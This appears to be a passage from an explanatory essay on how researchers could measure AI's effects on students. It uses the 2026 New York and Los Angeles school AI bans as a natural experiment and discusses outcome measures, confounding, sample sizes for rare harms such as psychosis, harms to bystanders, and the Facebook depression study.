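On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI, which could provide a natural experiment on a much larger scale. New York banned it up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14) for the school year (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the district's total (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). High schools may still use a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year.

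Most other districts are more permissive (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*), so researchers could compare New York with other cities in the same state, whose students take the same state tests, and Los Angeles with other large districts in California. They could also compare eighth grade with ninth within New York, since a citywide change, such as a budget cut, should affect both grades. However, ninth-graders also have some restrictions and have just changed schools.

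Researchers would need to choose the outcome carefully. Homework marks would be useless, because AI improves homework whether or not the student learns anything, so a successful ban might make marks fall. Supervised tests would be much better. To measure distress or dependence on chatbots, researchers would need surveys with the same questions before and after the ban, and September may already be too late for a good baseline. Reports of AI misuse would also be misleading, because teachers who have just received a ban to enforce will notice more violations, so the reporting rate would rise in New York and Los Angeles but not in the comparison districts.

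The main threat is that students will carry on using AI at home or on their phones. In this invented example, the ban cuts the share of students who use AI for schoolwork from 60% to 45%, and test scores rise by 0.6 points relative to other districts. Only 15% of students changed their behaviour, so the effect on each of them is

0.6 / 0.15 = 4 points

The average of 0.6 is the effect of the policy, and 4 is the effect of giving up AI among those who did. The second figure is correct only if the ban affected scores in no other way. But New York announced a screen-time policy on the same day, and Los Angeles had passed limits on screen time earlier in the summer. If less screen time raised scores by 0.3 points, the total rise would be 0.9 points and the calculation would give 6 instead of 4, because dividing by a small number magnifies the bias as well as the effect.

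New York has also paused software purchases and plans AI pilots in some schools, and its teachers can still use AI for much of their work. Researchers could exclude the pilot schools if the city publishes a list, but they can't easily separate out the effects of a policy that applies to every classroom. A district that cut screen time without restricting AI would be the best comparison.

Nearly a million students also provide less information than that number suggests, because only two districts made the decision. If a new reading curriculum or a teachers' strike changes scores in Los Angeles in the same year, data on more students there won't help researchers separate its effect from the ban's. Later policy changes could help. Both cities banned ChatGPT on school devices in the winter of 2022–23 and changed course within months. If one of them lifts its new ban in 2027 and the other doesn't,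 researchers can check whether any gains disappear only in the first city. And if dozens of smaller districts introduce bans at different times, the data will start to resemble those from Facebook's launch.

### Rare harms, bystanders and whole societies

Trials work best for common, mild harms that appear quickly. Suppose a severe harm, such as a psychotic episode, affects 1 in 10,000 people a year and a chatbot doubles the risk. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The OpenAI trial had about 110 people in each of its nine groups for a month, so the absence of catastrophes in its results is not evidence about how often they happen. A trial large enough to detect such a harm would also be unethical if the researchers had good reason to expect it. Case reports and medical records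 will remain the main evidence for such events.

Some harms fall on people who don't use the technology. If researchers blocked "nudify" apps on the phones of a randomly chosen half of the students in a school, the other half could still make fake nudes of anyone, so the victims would be spread across both groups. The trial would find no difference between the groups, however many victims there were. Comparing schools where nobody has the apps with schools where everyone can get them would reveal the harm, provided that few images spread between schools. The Facebook study compared colleges, so its estimate includes any effect on students who never joined.

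A local effect can also change size when everyone is exposed. A person who spends evenings with a chatbot during a trial can still ring a friend when they feel lonely. If most of their friends also spend their evenings with chatbots, fewer may pick up, and the harm could be much greater than a trial of unconnected people would show. The harm could also be smaller if people learn over the years to use chatbots more carefully.

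Braghieri and colleagues used their result to estimate how much of the rise in severe depression among students Facebook could explain. Facebook's arrival raised the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by about 3 percentage points, and that share rose by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that Facebook accounts for roughly 24% of the increase. The calculation assumes that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed the same for 15 years, and that harm does not accumulate with longer exposure. The researchers call these assumptions strong, and their finding that the effects grew with exposure casts doubt on the last one.
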